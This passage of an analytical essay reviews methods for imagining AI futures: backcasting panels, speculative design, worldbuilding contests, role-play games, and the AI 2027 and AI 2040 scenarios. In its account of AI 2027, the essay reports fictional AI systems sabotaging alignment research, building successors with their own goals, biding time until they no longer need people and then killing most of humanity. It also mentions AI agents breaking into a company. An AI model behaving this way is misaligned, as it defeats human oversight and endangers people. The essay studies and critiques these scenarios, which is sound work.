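The panel feared that a centralised AI running through every part of life would create heavy dependence and make society fragile, even with safeguards. It wanted AI ownership widely spread and small communities to govern themselves through "liquid democracy", in which people vote on an issue directly or delegate their vote to someone they trust. Individuals and communities could choose whether to use AI at all. In Emerson's terms, these measures cultivate alternatives, so that no single supplier gains much power.

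Köves and colleagues add that the vision does not require permanent dependence on technology, and that the level of dependence can change over time. This makes the relationship looser than the one between Licklider's fig tree and its insect. But a right to opt out does not guarantee that anyone can use it. The imagined hospital is free to cancel its software contract, but keeps it because only four of its twelve radiologists remain. Someone has to pay to keep alternatives available while nobody is using them, and the article does not discuss who would.

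Some parts of the vision are also in tension. AI is supposed to curb above-average consumption, yet people are supposed to make their own decisions without coercion. The panel wanted AI to monitor nature because no human can keep track of all the connections, but it also wanted humans to oversee that AI. Both tensions may be resolvable. For instance, people can sometimes check an answer they could not have worked out themselves. But a panel that drafts one agreed text without the pairwise checks of a morphological analysis can include contradictory goals without resolving them.

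### Who and what was missing

Fifteen of the sixteen participants were men, and all sixteen were white. The researchers tried to recruit a more diverse panel, and say that the result reflects who develops AI in Hungary. They list the lack of social and geographical variety as a further limitation. The panel also ran short of time. It touched on bias and inequality without going into detail and never mentioned EU regulation, although every participant was European. The panel's views are therefore weak evidence of what Hungarians want from AI, and even weaker evidence of what people elsewhere want.

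The article lists no participants from government. This is an awkward omission because the researchers expect regulation to help achieve the vision, and they address many of their recommendations to policymakers.

Köves and colleagues see it as a strength that the method helped to avoid pessimistic and extreme outcomes. But the organisers had asked for an ideal future, so we can't infer from the absence of disasters how likely they are. The AI the panel imagined can develop itself and still accepts human guidance, unlike the misaligned system in the British government's Take-Off scenario. A second session working back from a future to avoid, which Robinson also suggested, would have made the panel ask how oversight could fail.

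### Wanted or reachable?

A careful backward chain identifies what a future requires. For example, the region cannot have the hospitals it wants in 2045 without 40 new radiologists, so the ministry must fund training posts by 2030. But the chain does not give the ministry a new reason to spend the money. To show that this future is reachable, someone must also work through the chain forwards and explain how each step could follow from the one before, and why the people involved would take it.

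Backcasting is especially useful for showing that a future is out of reach. If local hospitals could teach only two new radiology trainees a year, the region would need twenty annual intakes to meet its 2045 goal, and the first would have had to start in 2021. The region would have to recruit from elsewhere, accept fewer radiologists or postpone its goal. A planner who had only described the desired hospitals of 2045 could easily have missed this problem.

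The Hungarian panel's goal for profit is harder to trace back to the present. Most participants agreed that profit-seeking must become less dominant if people, AI and nature are to live together more harmoniously. They thought this would spread the benefits of AI more fairly, let communities meet more of their needs locally, and make it easier to fight overconsumption. The article says very little about what would cause the change. Rewards for useful unpaid activity are one possible cause, but the article classes them as a precondition, so nothing on the map leads to them. It also cites regulation, but doesn't identify a law that would make profit matter less or explain why the companies that stand to lose would accept one.

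The vision itself contains a reason to expect the opposite. If AI reproduces the motives of its users, AI built for profit-seeking companies will tend to strengthen the profit motive. People would have to change their values first, despite the influence of the systems they already use. A workshop leader writing for SCRIPTS, a research group in Berlin, describes a similar weakness in other positive visions of the future. They often rely on unrealistic assumptions about human nature, such as the belief that well-informed people will automatically make the right decisions.

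A more useful chain would contain claims that critics could dispute one at a time. For example, public bodies and cooperatives might have to run half of all AI services by 2050. To do so, they might need their own data centres by 2040, and before that a parliament willing to pay for them. Critics could then identify the weakest link, and defenders could try to repair it. Such links are harder to skip in a continuous story like the plan *AI 2040*.

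Köves and colleagues mainly wanted to widen the debate, and they recommend using backcasting alongside forecasting and modelling. Their study shows what future one group of experts wanted and what those experts took for granted, but it gives almost no evidence that anyone could achieve that future by 2060.

### The Dutch projects years later

People might act on a vision even if its creators never showed it was reachable. To investigate this, Quist revisited three Dutch projects on food and land five to ten years after they ended.

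Participants in the first project, Novel Protein Foods, worked from 1993 to 1997 on replacing meat with other sources of protein. In their vision for 2040, these sources would replace 40 per cent of meat, according to lecture slides from TU Delft (2007). The Dutch government and companies paid for the project, which involved 30 researchers and nine institutes. Participants in the second project, over the same years, looked for ways to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management on the same land. The third project, from 1998 to 2000, concerned sustainable eating at home.

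All three projects produced visions and plans for further work, and participants in all of them came to see the problems differently. Quist found considerable follow-up to the protein and land-use projects, mostly in research, but very little to the household project. Companies also invested in developing new protein foods and bringing them to market. Still, even the protein and land-use projects had led only to niches, small areas of new activity within a food and farming system that otherwise continued as before. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting: From vision to niche* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) is a later article on this work.

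According to Quist, follow-up was more likely when senior managers protected a project, when participants contributed money as well as time, and when somebody championed the vision. It was also more likely when a project had a single vision rather than several competing ones and gave the main participants real influence. A strong focus on academic results made it less likely. The organisers of the household project had omitted the fifth step, getting others to adopt the results, from their method because they considered it very difficult.

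These findings are plausible, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of so many factors. The household project had also had less time to produce results. More importantly, Quist had no comparison group of similar topics without a backcasting project, so some of the research on meat substitutes might have happened anyway. He had also worked on the protein project and conducted the household one, so he was not a detached observer. But he reports the worst outcome for the household project, so there is little sign that he favored his own work.

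In the successful projects, organisations joined and left, and the people involved adjusted the vision as they went rather than carrying out a fixed chain of steps. The vision gave them a common direction, but they also had to find money, most of which came from the government. This is evidence that a vision can help organise people who have resources. It does little to show that working backwards from the vision improved their plans, particularly as the backward step was the least developed part of the method.

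The Hungarian study has only some of the features that Quist associates with follow-up. It produced a single vision, which should help. But it was an academic project with a grant from Hungary's research funding office, and the article mentions no company or ministry that agreed to carry out any of the steps. If the Dutch experience is a guide, little will come of the study unless an organisation with money takes it up. The date for the first set of steps, 2025, has passed, so a follow-up study could begin by finding out whether anyone took them.

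## What do design, fiction and role-play add?

The Hungarian panel wanted people to keep overseeing AI in 2060, but it never had to decide who would do this or what they would do when they disagreed with the AI. A report can leave gaps like this without anyone noticing. A designer who makes an object from the future has to fill them in, and so does a writer who follows one person through a day there. In role-play, participants also have to react to a situation that other people keep changing.

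### A letter from 2045

Suppose the region with the scan-reading software asks a designer to make the letter a patient will receive in 2045. The software has found nothing wrong. The patient can tick a box to have a radiologist read the scan as well, but this takes eleven weeks and costs £140. The ministry's plan specified 60 radiologists and a date, but not the wait, the price or the tick box. Officials who read the letter might find that they would all tick the box for their own children, and that nobody knows who is liable if a patient leaves it blank and the software was wrong.

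The letter is an example of speculative design, which means making objects, images or stories from an imagined future to provoke discussion of it. The British designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby made the best-known case for it in *Speculative Everything* (2013). They wanted some designers to ask "what if" questions instead of solving problems for clients, so that people could discuss which futures they would prefer. The imagined future can be improbable, as long as people learn something from it. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes speculative design from critical design, which sets out to cause controversy and rejects the assumption that technology must always offer a solution.

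Design fiction relies more on storytelling. *Design Fiction* (2009), an essay by the American designer and engineer Julian Bleecker, describes it as a mixture of design, science fact and science fiction, in which objects serve as props for stories about the future. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who coined the term, defined it as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". A diegetic prototype is an object that works inside a story, whether or not anyone could build it. Design fiction overlaps with speculative design. The letter would become design fiction if the designer also wrote about a patient deciding whether to tick the box.

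These methods can describe a future in detail without explaining how it came about. Sanchez and colleagues write that studies of the distant future in their own field, human-computer interaction, often skip the steps needed to get there. The letter from 2045 also doesn't explain why the wait is eleven weeks. Worldbuilding, or working out an imagined society in enough detail to check its parts against each other, can include that history.

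### A contest for hopeful worlds

In early 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, offered more than $100,000 in prizes for imagined worlds with advanced AI. It thought the media showed too many dystopias, and that people need to know what they are aiming for before they can steer technology towards it. Every entry had to accept the same conditions:

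- The year is 2045, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
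- The world still has problems, but it has avoided large wars and other disasters on a global scale.
- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

Entrants had to supply a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for each year. They also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in the life of someone in 2045, and made a picture, video, piece of music or other non-text work. They then answered 14 questions, most in under 250 words. Some questions were about AI, such as how the world had kept AGI safe and avoided an arms race. Others were about the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent, or which human rights Americans enjoyed less than in 2022.

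According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. The parts of each entry had to fit together, which made it harder to be vague. If a story showed an AI doctor in every village but the poorest people lived no longer than before, the entrant had to explain why or change part of the entry.

Several readers of the announcement objected that the conditions contradicted one another. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought it impossible that the world would still look familiar after five years. An organiser replied that such a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed, and that the contest changed one thing at a time to keep the world imaginable. This is a reasonable design for an exercise, but it means that the entries provide no evidence about whether AGI would leave the balance of power intact.

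Another reader's more serious objection was that entrants who need a good outcome can make AI easy to control. If people had been asked in January 2020 for hopeful stories about the coming pandemic, many would have written about a less infectious virus or masks that worked better than real ones, and a government that planned on that basis would have failed. The reader proposed allowing difficult actions but not convenient facts, so a world could be saved by a treaty that was very hard to negotiate, but not by a lucky discovery that AI is naturally obedient. The Future of Life Institute later explained that its conditions were meant to make entrants work out how to avoid wars and catastrophes. The timeline does require entrants to give a cause for the good outcome, but they also choose how well that cause works.

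### Core Central and its inspectors

A team of seven Cambridge researchers, five of them from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), won joint second prize in the FLI Worldbuilding Contest with a world in which most countries rely on a single AI system. CSER's announcement, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), describes how the system operates. A supercomputer under Antarctica, called Core Central, directs a network of continental and regional "Cores" that handle administration. Most people rarely notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. They deal instead with "Avatars", often embodied and jovial, who work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. People no longer need to work to live, and many study or take up hobbies.

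John Burden, one of the team, explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that governments adopted the system voluntarily because it was useful, and others followed when they saw the benefits. By 2045 the countries are about to vote on whether to merge. The team chose a single AGI partly because two powerful systems with slightly different goals might fight over how best to help humanity, with people caught in between.

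Burden hoped for a balance in which AI restrains the worst aspects of humanity while people keep the AI in check, though he acknowledged that centralisation could lead to totalitarianism. A United Nations agency does much of the checking, through officers who make sure that Core Central takes account of many values and cultures.

This balance looks doubtful. An AI system created the agency, and some of its officers are Avatars, which receive instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check. The human officers might be more independent, but the system has taught many of their fellow citizens and treats them when they are ill. People have nowhere else to go for these services, because the team deliberately avoided a rival AGI. Core Central needs people to tell it what they value, but could perhaps learn this by watching them. In Emerson's terms, this is close to one-sided dependence,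 even though its creators hoped for mutual restraint.

The team had to invent an institution and staff it, whereas a report could have just promised "strong human oversight." As a result, a reader can see where the oversight might fail and suggest a fix, such as barring Avatars from the agency. Such a fix would still not explain why a system that controls so much would obey the inspectors.

### When the watch goes missing

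The Cambridge team were professional researchers, several of whom study AI or its risks. In *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to ten Black Americans who use AI but don't build it. They recruited people through online networks and community group chats. Of the 172 who answered a screening survey, 71 qualified, and ten completed the workshops and received a $50 voucher. Seven were women and three were men, all were aged 18 to 34, and eight had a bachelor's degree. The lead researcher, who is also Black American, ran both workshops and was the only member of the team to meet the participants.

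The researcher asked participants to imagine a world where people and AI live together harmoniously. Each person attended one 90-minute online workshop. The method came from Exquisite Corpse, a Surrealist game in which several people draw parts of a body without seeing the whole. Three people wrote each story. The first had eight minutes to introduce a character and a world, the second had eight minutes to describe a crisis, and the third had eight minutes to resolve it. Writers could see only part of what came before, so the third could not read the first writer's contribution. Participants then moved on to other stories and afterwards discussed the results.

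The two workshops produced ten stories. In one, set in 2100, sixteen-year-old Sandy wakes and finds that the watch that plans her day has disappeared. She doesn't know what to wear to school, and she can't leave her bedroom because the watch set the code for the lock. She shouts until maintenance workers let her out, gets through the day, and orders a replacement, which takes weeks to arrive. By then she has learned to rely on the watch less. In another story, a student's AI assistant cooks the wrong meals, muddles the calendar and sends nonsense to friends. The student buys a paper calendar, finds a tutor in the neighbourhood and learns to cook.

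Basoah and colleagues call this pattern "hopeful failure". When the AI breaks down, characters discover abilities and relationships that automation had hidden from them. In the discussion, one participant said that her generation could always go back to pen and paper.

The breakdowns and the human recoveries were largely built into the exercise. The researchers found the breakdowns striking because they had asked for harmony, but they had also asked the second writer for a problem beneath the "seemingly harmonious surface" and suggested that the AI had played a significant role in it. The third writer then had to say how the main character solved the conflict. Participants were free to choose the kind of recovery, and several chose neighbours, cooking and paper over a better machine.

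Even this pattern comes mainly from the first workshop, and only three stories fit it closely. The third is about a fighter whose AI fails him in the biggest match of his career, and it isn't entirely clear whether he wins. Another story from the same workshop ends with the government crushing a movement against putting AI into people's minds. In the second workshop, a woman's translation glasses can't process a stranger's accent, and she fixes them by visiting a "great Eye" that updates the software. The stories within each workshop resembled one another, practical in the first and full of centaurs and vampires in the second, probably because participants had moved between stories. The study therefore provides closer to two independent observations than ten.

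The stories also make recovery look easier than it might be. Sandy has never lived without AI, yet she copes within a day. That is believable for choosing clothes, but a hospital that has lost eight of its twelve radiologists can't get them back in a day. A failure can bring back skills that people have stopped using, but not skills that they never learned or that left with the staff. To tell these apart, planners could list the tasks that AI does for a hospital, ask who could take over each one tomorrow, and then have those people try it for a day.

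### Playing out an AI race

Sandy's three authors took turns, and none of them had anything to gain from her losing her watch. In a tabletop exercise, participants act for governments, companies or AI systems, and often want incompatible things. Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running exercises of this kind about AI. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described its early versions in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), after two years of development and more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. They intended it both for exploring possible futures and for training people who develop AI or make policy about it. (The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, also runs a tabletop exercise.)

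In the usual version, teams play the US and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. Each round, they decide on policies, negotiate with other teams and choose which AI research to fund. The research follows a "technology tree", in which some discoveries unlock others. Teams can act openly or in secret, and facilitators roll dice to settle actions whose success is uncertain. AI becomes more powerful over the rounds, until a team may be able to build a system that transforms the world.

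Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They report several recurring patterns:

- Racing to build more powerful AI destabilises the world, and avoiding catastrophe usually depends on international cooperation.
- Teams often reach international agreements, but then struggle to make them hold.
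- Cybersecurity matters a great deal, since a team's lead is worth little if a rival can steal it.
- The interests of companies and their governments come apart.
- An unexpected crisis can change the direction of the whole game.

These patterns come partly from the rules. The designers decided which teams exist, what each can do and how quickly the technology tree leads to dangerous systems. If the tree ended earlier, fewer games would end in disaster. The report also relies on what facilitators noticed and remembered, which is weaker evidence than a record outsiders could code and count. So the 43 games can't show that a real race is likely.

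Role-play games are better evidence about how an AI race can continue when nobody wants it. A player who has read about arms races may believe she would slow down, but in the game she has to decide when a rival has just announced a breakthrough and may be hiding another. If she speeds up, she learns something about the pressure on a real official, and the other teams learn that they helped create it. A written scenario can describe the same pressure, but its author decides whether the official gives in.

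### Do players predict real decisions?

Defenders of role-play can point to experiments in which it predicted decisions in real conflicts better than experts did. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green ran the main series. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he took six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and disguised them so that participants would not recognise them. Participants then picked from a list the decision they thought the parties had made.

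Green compared three methods of forecasting decisions in conflicts. Using unaided judgement, 290 people, mostly students, made 207 forecasts, and an average of 28 per cent were correct across the conflicts. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, made 99 forecasts and got 37 per cent right. Another 933 people, in 158 groups, role-played the parties to the conflicts. Green treated each group's final decision as its forecast, and 64 per cent were correct.

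Experts who relied on their own judgement were little better than students at forecasting decisions in conflicts. In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Green and Scott Armstrong, a fellow forecasting researcher, found that experts were right 32 per cent of the time and students 29 per cent, across eight conflicts. They also tested whether thinking carefully about each party's position was enough. In *Role Thinking* (2011), which used nine conflicts, people who did this were right about a third of the time, only slightly more often than by guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. Interaction therefore seems to matter more than thinking about each party's position. One person will struggle to work out how a side will respond to an offer that it has provoked from the other, but a group can act out the exchange and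 see. Part of the advantage might also come from combining the efforts of about six people in each forecast.

The effect is large, but there are good reasons to doubt that it carries over to AI. Green's participants chose from a short list that contained the right answer, whereas any list written for 2040 may omit the most important outcome. The conflicts were also between people. A student has some idea of how an angry nurse would respond to an insulting offer, but not of what a highly capable AI would want or whether it would hide its aims. Organisers could have an existing model play the AI, but its behaviour might be a poor guide to that of a much more capable successor.

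Much of the uncertainty about AI is also technical. Players can act out how two governments respond to a breakthrough, but they can't find out whether it will happen by negotiating. In Intelligence Rising, the technology tree and the dice determine that. Finally, Green could check his groups' decisions against what had happened, whereas the AI games have no outcomes to check yet. Even in his experiments, more than a third of the groups were wrong.

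Role-play probably carries over best to narrow questions that involve only people and organisations. For instance, managers from the 300 hospitals that share a software supplier could act out a sudden doubling of its price, with some playing the supplier and others the hospitals. They could see whether the buying group holds together when the supplier offers one large hospital a private discount. This resembles the disputes that Green studied, and the hospitals could eventually compare the result with a real negotiation.

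### Whose nightmare is it?

Another objection to speculative design is that it often reflects its makers' privilege. The Brazilian design researchers Luiza Prado and Pedro Oliveira made this case in *Questioning the "critical" in Speculative & Critical Design* (2014). They were responding to *Republic of Salivation*, a project by Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta that the Museum of Modern Art in New York had featured online. It imagined a government that responds to food shortages by rationing food according to people's jobs. Prado and Oliveira pointed out that much of the world already faces hunger. A designer who presents hunger as a speculative future is imagining other people's problems reaching people like the designer.

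The same thing can happen with hopeful futures. Sanchez and colleagues note that the American computer scientist Mark Weiser's vision, one of the most influential in computing, mostly reproduced the ideals of the American middle class. In the letter from 2045, the £140 fee would slightly annoy some patients, but others couldn't pay it, and a designer who could easily afford it might never think to discuss it.

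A related criticism is that the work ends in an exhibition, where visitors may argue about an unsettling object but the people who could change anything never see it. Dunne and Raby defend design outside the marketplace because galleries and universities can show ideas that no company would pay to develop. This is a reason to show the objects in galleries, but it leaves open how they would affect a decision elsewhere.

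Other practitioners have taken their objects directly to decision-makers. Anab Jain, co-founder of the London design studio Superflux, described an example in her talk *Why we need to imagine different futures* (2017). Her studio was working with officials in the United Arab Emirates on the country's energy future, and one official said he could never tell his son to stop driving. The designers had prepared air samples that approximated the pollution of 2030 if people's behaviour did not change, and they invited the officials to smell them. The next day, Jain said, the government announced that it would invest billions of dollars in renewable energy. She added that nobody knows what part the exercise played. Its part was probably small, because governments rarely decide on investments of that size overnight. But the officials had some influence over the future they were shown, which most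 museum visitors do not.

Researchers have also responded by changing who imagines the futures. Basoah and colleagues cite an earlier project with working-class residents of Detroit, and work by Christina Harrington and colleagues showing that even participatory workshops can put off the communities they hope to include, because designers' craft supplies and jargon can seem childish or alien. Changing the participants addresses the criticism about privilege better than the criticism about exhibitions. Participants in the AI workshops described software that failed to understand accents, a problem some of them had experienced themselves, but their stories went into a conference paper that no maker of translation glasses had agreed to read.

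The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the worldbuilding contest, hoped to find policy ideas in the entries. It said that several of its existing policy initiatives had begun at a worldbuilding event in 2019, but its announcement did not name them, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the event contributed. A sponsor could make a contest's influence on policy easier to trace by publishing which ideas it took from the entries, what it did with each, and why it dropped the others.

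## What can one detailed storyline show that a set of scenarios cannot?

In the British government's Take-Off scenario, a misaligned AI system is already in charge of critical systems. Officials can test a policy against that future without knowing who put the system in charge, when, or what warnings they ignored. The AI Futures Project writes long storylines that try to supply such details. Its *AI 2027* (April 2025) is exploratory and follows events month by month to two endings. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is normative and describes a slowdown that the United States and China negotiate.

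### From better code to a committee vote

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025. AI systems get steadily better at programming, and by early 2026 AI software research moves 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone. A year later China steals model weights from OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. During 2027 AI takes over the research itself. Within about a year it goes from automating coding to superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

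OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, the work meant to keep its aims in line with theirs. Someone resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and company managers has to vote on whether to slow down. In the race ending, which the team thought more likely, the company carries on and the AI builds successors that share its own goals. From 2028 robots build more robots, while people go on approving decisions they no longer control. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which turns out to work, although the company has only a few months to check it. Even then, a very small group may end up with most of the power.

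Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, that the AI in the race ending waits until it could almost certainly survive without people. In Emerson's terms, people still have power over the AI for some time after it has outgrown them intellectually, because it depends on them. Nobody in the story uses that power because each government fears that if it holds back, the other will build the robots first. A scenario that describes only the world of 2030 would leave out both this period and the reason people don't use their power during it.

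### Who wrote it, and in what order

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the project. Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed it.

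Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the team wrote down its best guess at the most likely continuation at each moment. Lifland noticed a problem with doing this too literally. Suppose that in any given month there is a 3 per cent chance of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the likeliest month will never include such an event, yet over two years the chance of at least one is about 52 per cent:

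1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

The team therefore tried to avoid a future that was too normal, though Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises. Some details were guesses that the writers considered unlikely. Lifland recalls putting the chance that the AI would end up with the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. A story that combines many such guesses is much less likely than any one of them.

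The title year, 2027, was also less certain than it looked. When the team began writing, it was Kokotajlo's median for AI that could match top human experts, meaning that he thought such AI was as likely to come earlier as later. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a lower milestone, was 2030. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. The median can be later than the most likely year because the less likely years after it stretch on for decades.

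The published forecasts of timelines and of the speed of later progress came too late to change the story much, because moving events to 2028 or halving their pace would by then have meant a great deal of rewriting. The story was not calculated from these forecasts, which Lifland describes as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

The writers added a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident, and partly to see what success would require. They tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took much longer than two or three months, but could not find a believable way for governments to allow that much time. In a set of scenarios, an analyst can simply give a world top marks for security and cooperation, as the British government did with Augmented Growth. Lifland and his colleagues had to show how a world with stolen weights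 and a rival close behind could get there. Their failure doesn't prove that there is no way, especially as they had already assumed a very fast year, but it helped them see that getting governments to allow enough time was the hard part.

### Four hours in April 2027

The team also tested its ideas in a tabletop exercise, which it had run more than 30 times by the time AI 2027 came out. Players included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Like Intelligence Rising, the exercise is a game about an AI race. It takes 8 to 14 players about four hours and starts in April 2027 of the storyline, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights.

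Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments react too slowly and the leading company ends up with the power, and sometimes the AI turns out to be misaligned. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan occasionally gets invaded, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

The AI Futures Project starts the game in April 2027 because that is the last point at which its storyline feels anything like a robust prediction. After that, governments would consider extreme measures. But the starting position already includes most of what a sceptic would dispute.

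### Marking the first year

One advantage of a dated story is that people can check it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the pace of real progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. A score of 100 per cent would mean that real progress had been as fast as progress in the story.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
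| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the numerical measures had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The team reached this figure by averaging the predictions by category, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging them individually gives a higher mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging by category seems right, since a company can buy computer chips on schedule without getting the AI it hoped for.

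The 65 per cent can be turned into new dates. AI 2027 appeared 21 months before the start of 2027, when its explosive year begins, and 33 months before the end of it:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months
33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

If we count from April 2025, the explosive year would then stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

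The speedup that AI gives to AI research is the most important measure for the story and among the hardest to score. It was well behind the story's schedule, mainly because the team had overestimated the speedup at the start. A METR trial later found that open-source programmers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project says it badly wants better data on the speedup.

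Most of the qualitative predictions seemed to hold up, but some were easy to get right. A few described things already true at publication, and others were too vague to be proved wrong, such as the claim that companies would update their models "frequently". The team had also predicted that there would be no more chatbot outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. It left open whether an episode in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" counted, given that users had partly provoked it.

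Nobody could score the claim that OpenBrain's AI was "aligned". One reader replied to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* that scoring it is impossible until something goes seriously wrong. The story's most alarming events, such as the theft of the weights and the AI's betrayal, are set after 2025, so they could not be scored either. Correctly predicting a company's revenue is some evidence about the speed of progress, but almost none about the goals a superintelligent AI would have.

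Kokotajlo's median reached 2030 in late 2025, and in January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had pushed his timeline back. By August 2026 he had moved it earlier, telling Lawfare that it was now probably 2028. When the interviewer mentioned research suggesting that AI still lacked creativity, he replied that AI in the story doesn't manage this sort of thing until mid-2027 either.

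The next predictions can be checked at the end of 2026. By then in the story, the leading company is earning $55 billion a year and AI software research is running at 1.9 times its normal speed. In a central run of the original timelines model, AI can also by then complete programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with an 80 per cent success rate. The team warned that the length of tasks AI can complete would become harder to measure as AI improved.

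### The dispute over 300 lines of code

The most thorough attack on AI 2027 was on the model behind its dates, which had about 300 lines of code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), written by a computational physicist under a pseudonym, went through the model's assumptions one by one. It argued that they had neither a good theoretical justification nor a good fit with past data.

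Much of the argument was about the shape of a curve. METR measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete, and this length has been doubling at intervals. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks and each doubling takes four months. It needs 11 doublings to reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, and gets there in 44 months. But suppose that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Then it needs only about 27 months, and after 40 months the curve goes to infinity:

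4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time, the limit doubles to 80 months. Acceleration is intuitively plausible, because someone who can run a ten-year project probably needs few new skills to run a twenty-year one. But a small change in the assumed rate moves the date by years, and a short run of past data isn't enough to determine which rate is right. titotal thought the arguments for the accelerating curve were conceptually flawed, and objected especially to people making life decisions based on such a model.

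Lifland had checked the critique for errors before it appeared. He told AXRP that he agreed with some of its technical points and had changed the model in response. He also said that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. He rejected the suggestion that such modelling has little value, and has defended the model as the least bad one available. titotal wrote that most of the objections survived a June 2025 update. The team released a much larger revision in December 2025, but Lifland acknowledges that its results can still change a lot depending on how fast the doublings are assumed to speed up. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the dispute, traces many of the disagreements to how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places.

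titotal had the better of the argument about the curve, I would say, were the question only whether the model could support a date. It matters less for the storyline, because the date came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024 that AI was already good at most things except long tasks. Refuting the model therefore doesn't refute the story. It does leave the title year with much less support than the graphs suggested.

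### Plan A and its four rivals

AI 2027 was a best guess at what would happen. The AI Futures Project spent a year working on its successor, *AI 2040*, and the launch post introduced Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The team doesn't expect governments to adopt the policy, but it does predict what would follow if they did. *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the message as slowing everything down so that the world is ready for superintelligence when it comes.

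In the storyline, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months and then resumes slowly. By 2035 AI matches the best professionals in almost every field, and superintelligence comes in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the plan. Even with this delay, the team's economic model has world output growing 70 per cent a year during the 2030s, or about 200-fold over the decade.

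The story compares this with four other choices that an American president could make:

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | No |
| C | Slows by a few months but keeps its lead | No |
| B | Slows down and holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
| A | Develops AI slowly and openly, with each side inspecting the other | Yes |
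| S | Shuts down the development of new frontier models | Yes |

Kokotajlo is the leading advocate of Plan A, but he expects something else to happen. He originally thought Plan A 15 per cent likely and Plan D 30 per cent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, he changed these estimates to 18 and 20 per cent, according to his interviewer at Lawfare.

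The comparison helps show Plan A's drawbacks and what the plan avoids, but it leaves out some options. Kokotajlo points out that a country could slow down alone and hope that China follows. A reader of the launch post found no branch in which the American government takes over the AI companies, though it has the legal power to do so and voters might like the idea.

### Would the plan survive its own story?

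The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a method called "scenario scrutiny", in which a policy passes if someone can write a detailed, plausible story where the policy makes the world better. The paper recommends asking at every step what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by acting differently, given what everyone else is doing. If the story depends on China ignoring an obvious chance to cheat, the writer has to explain why it would.

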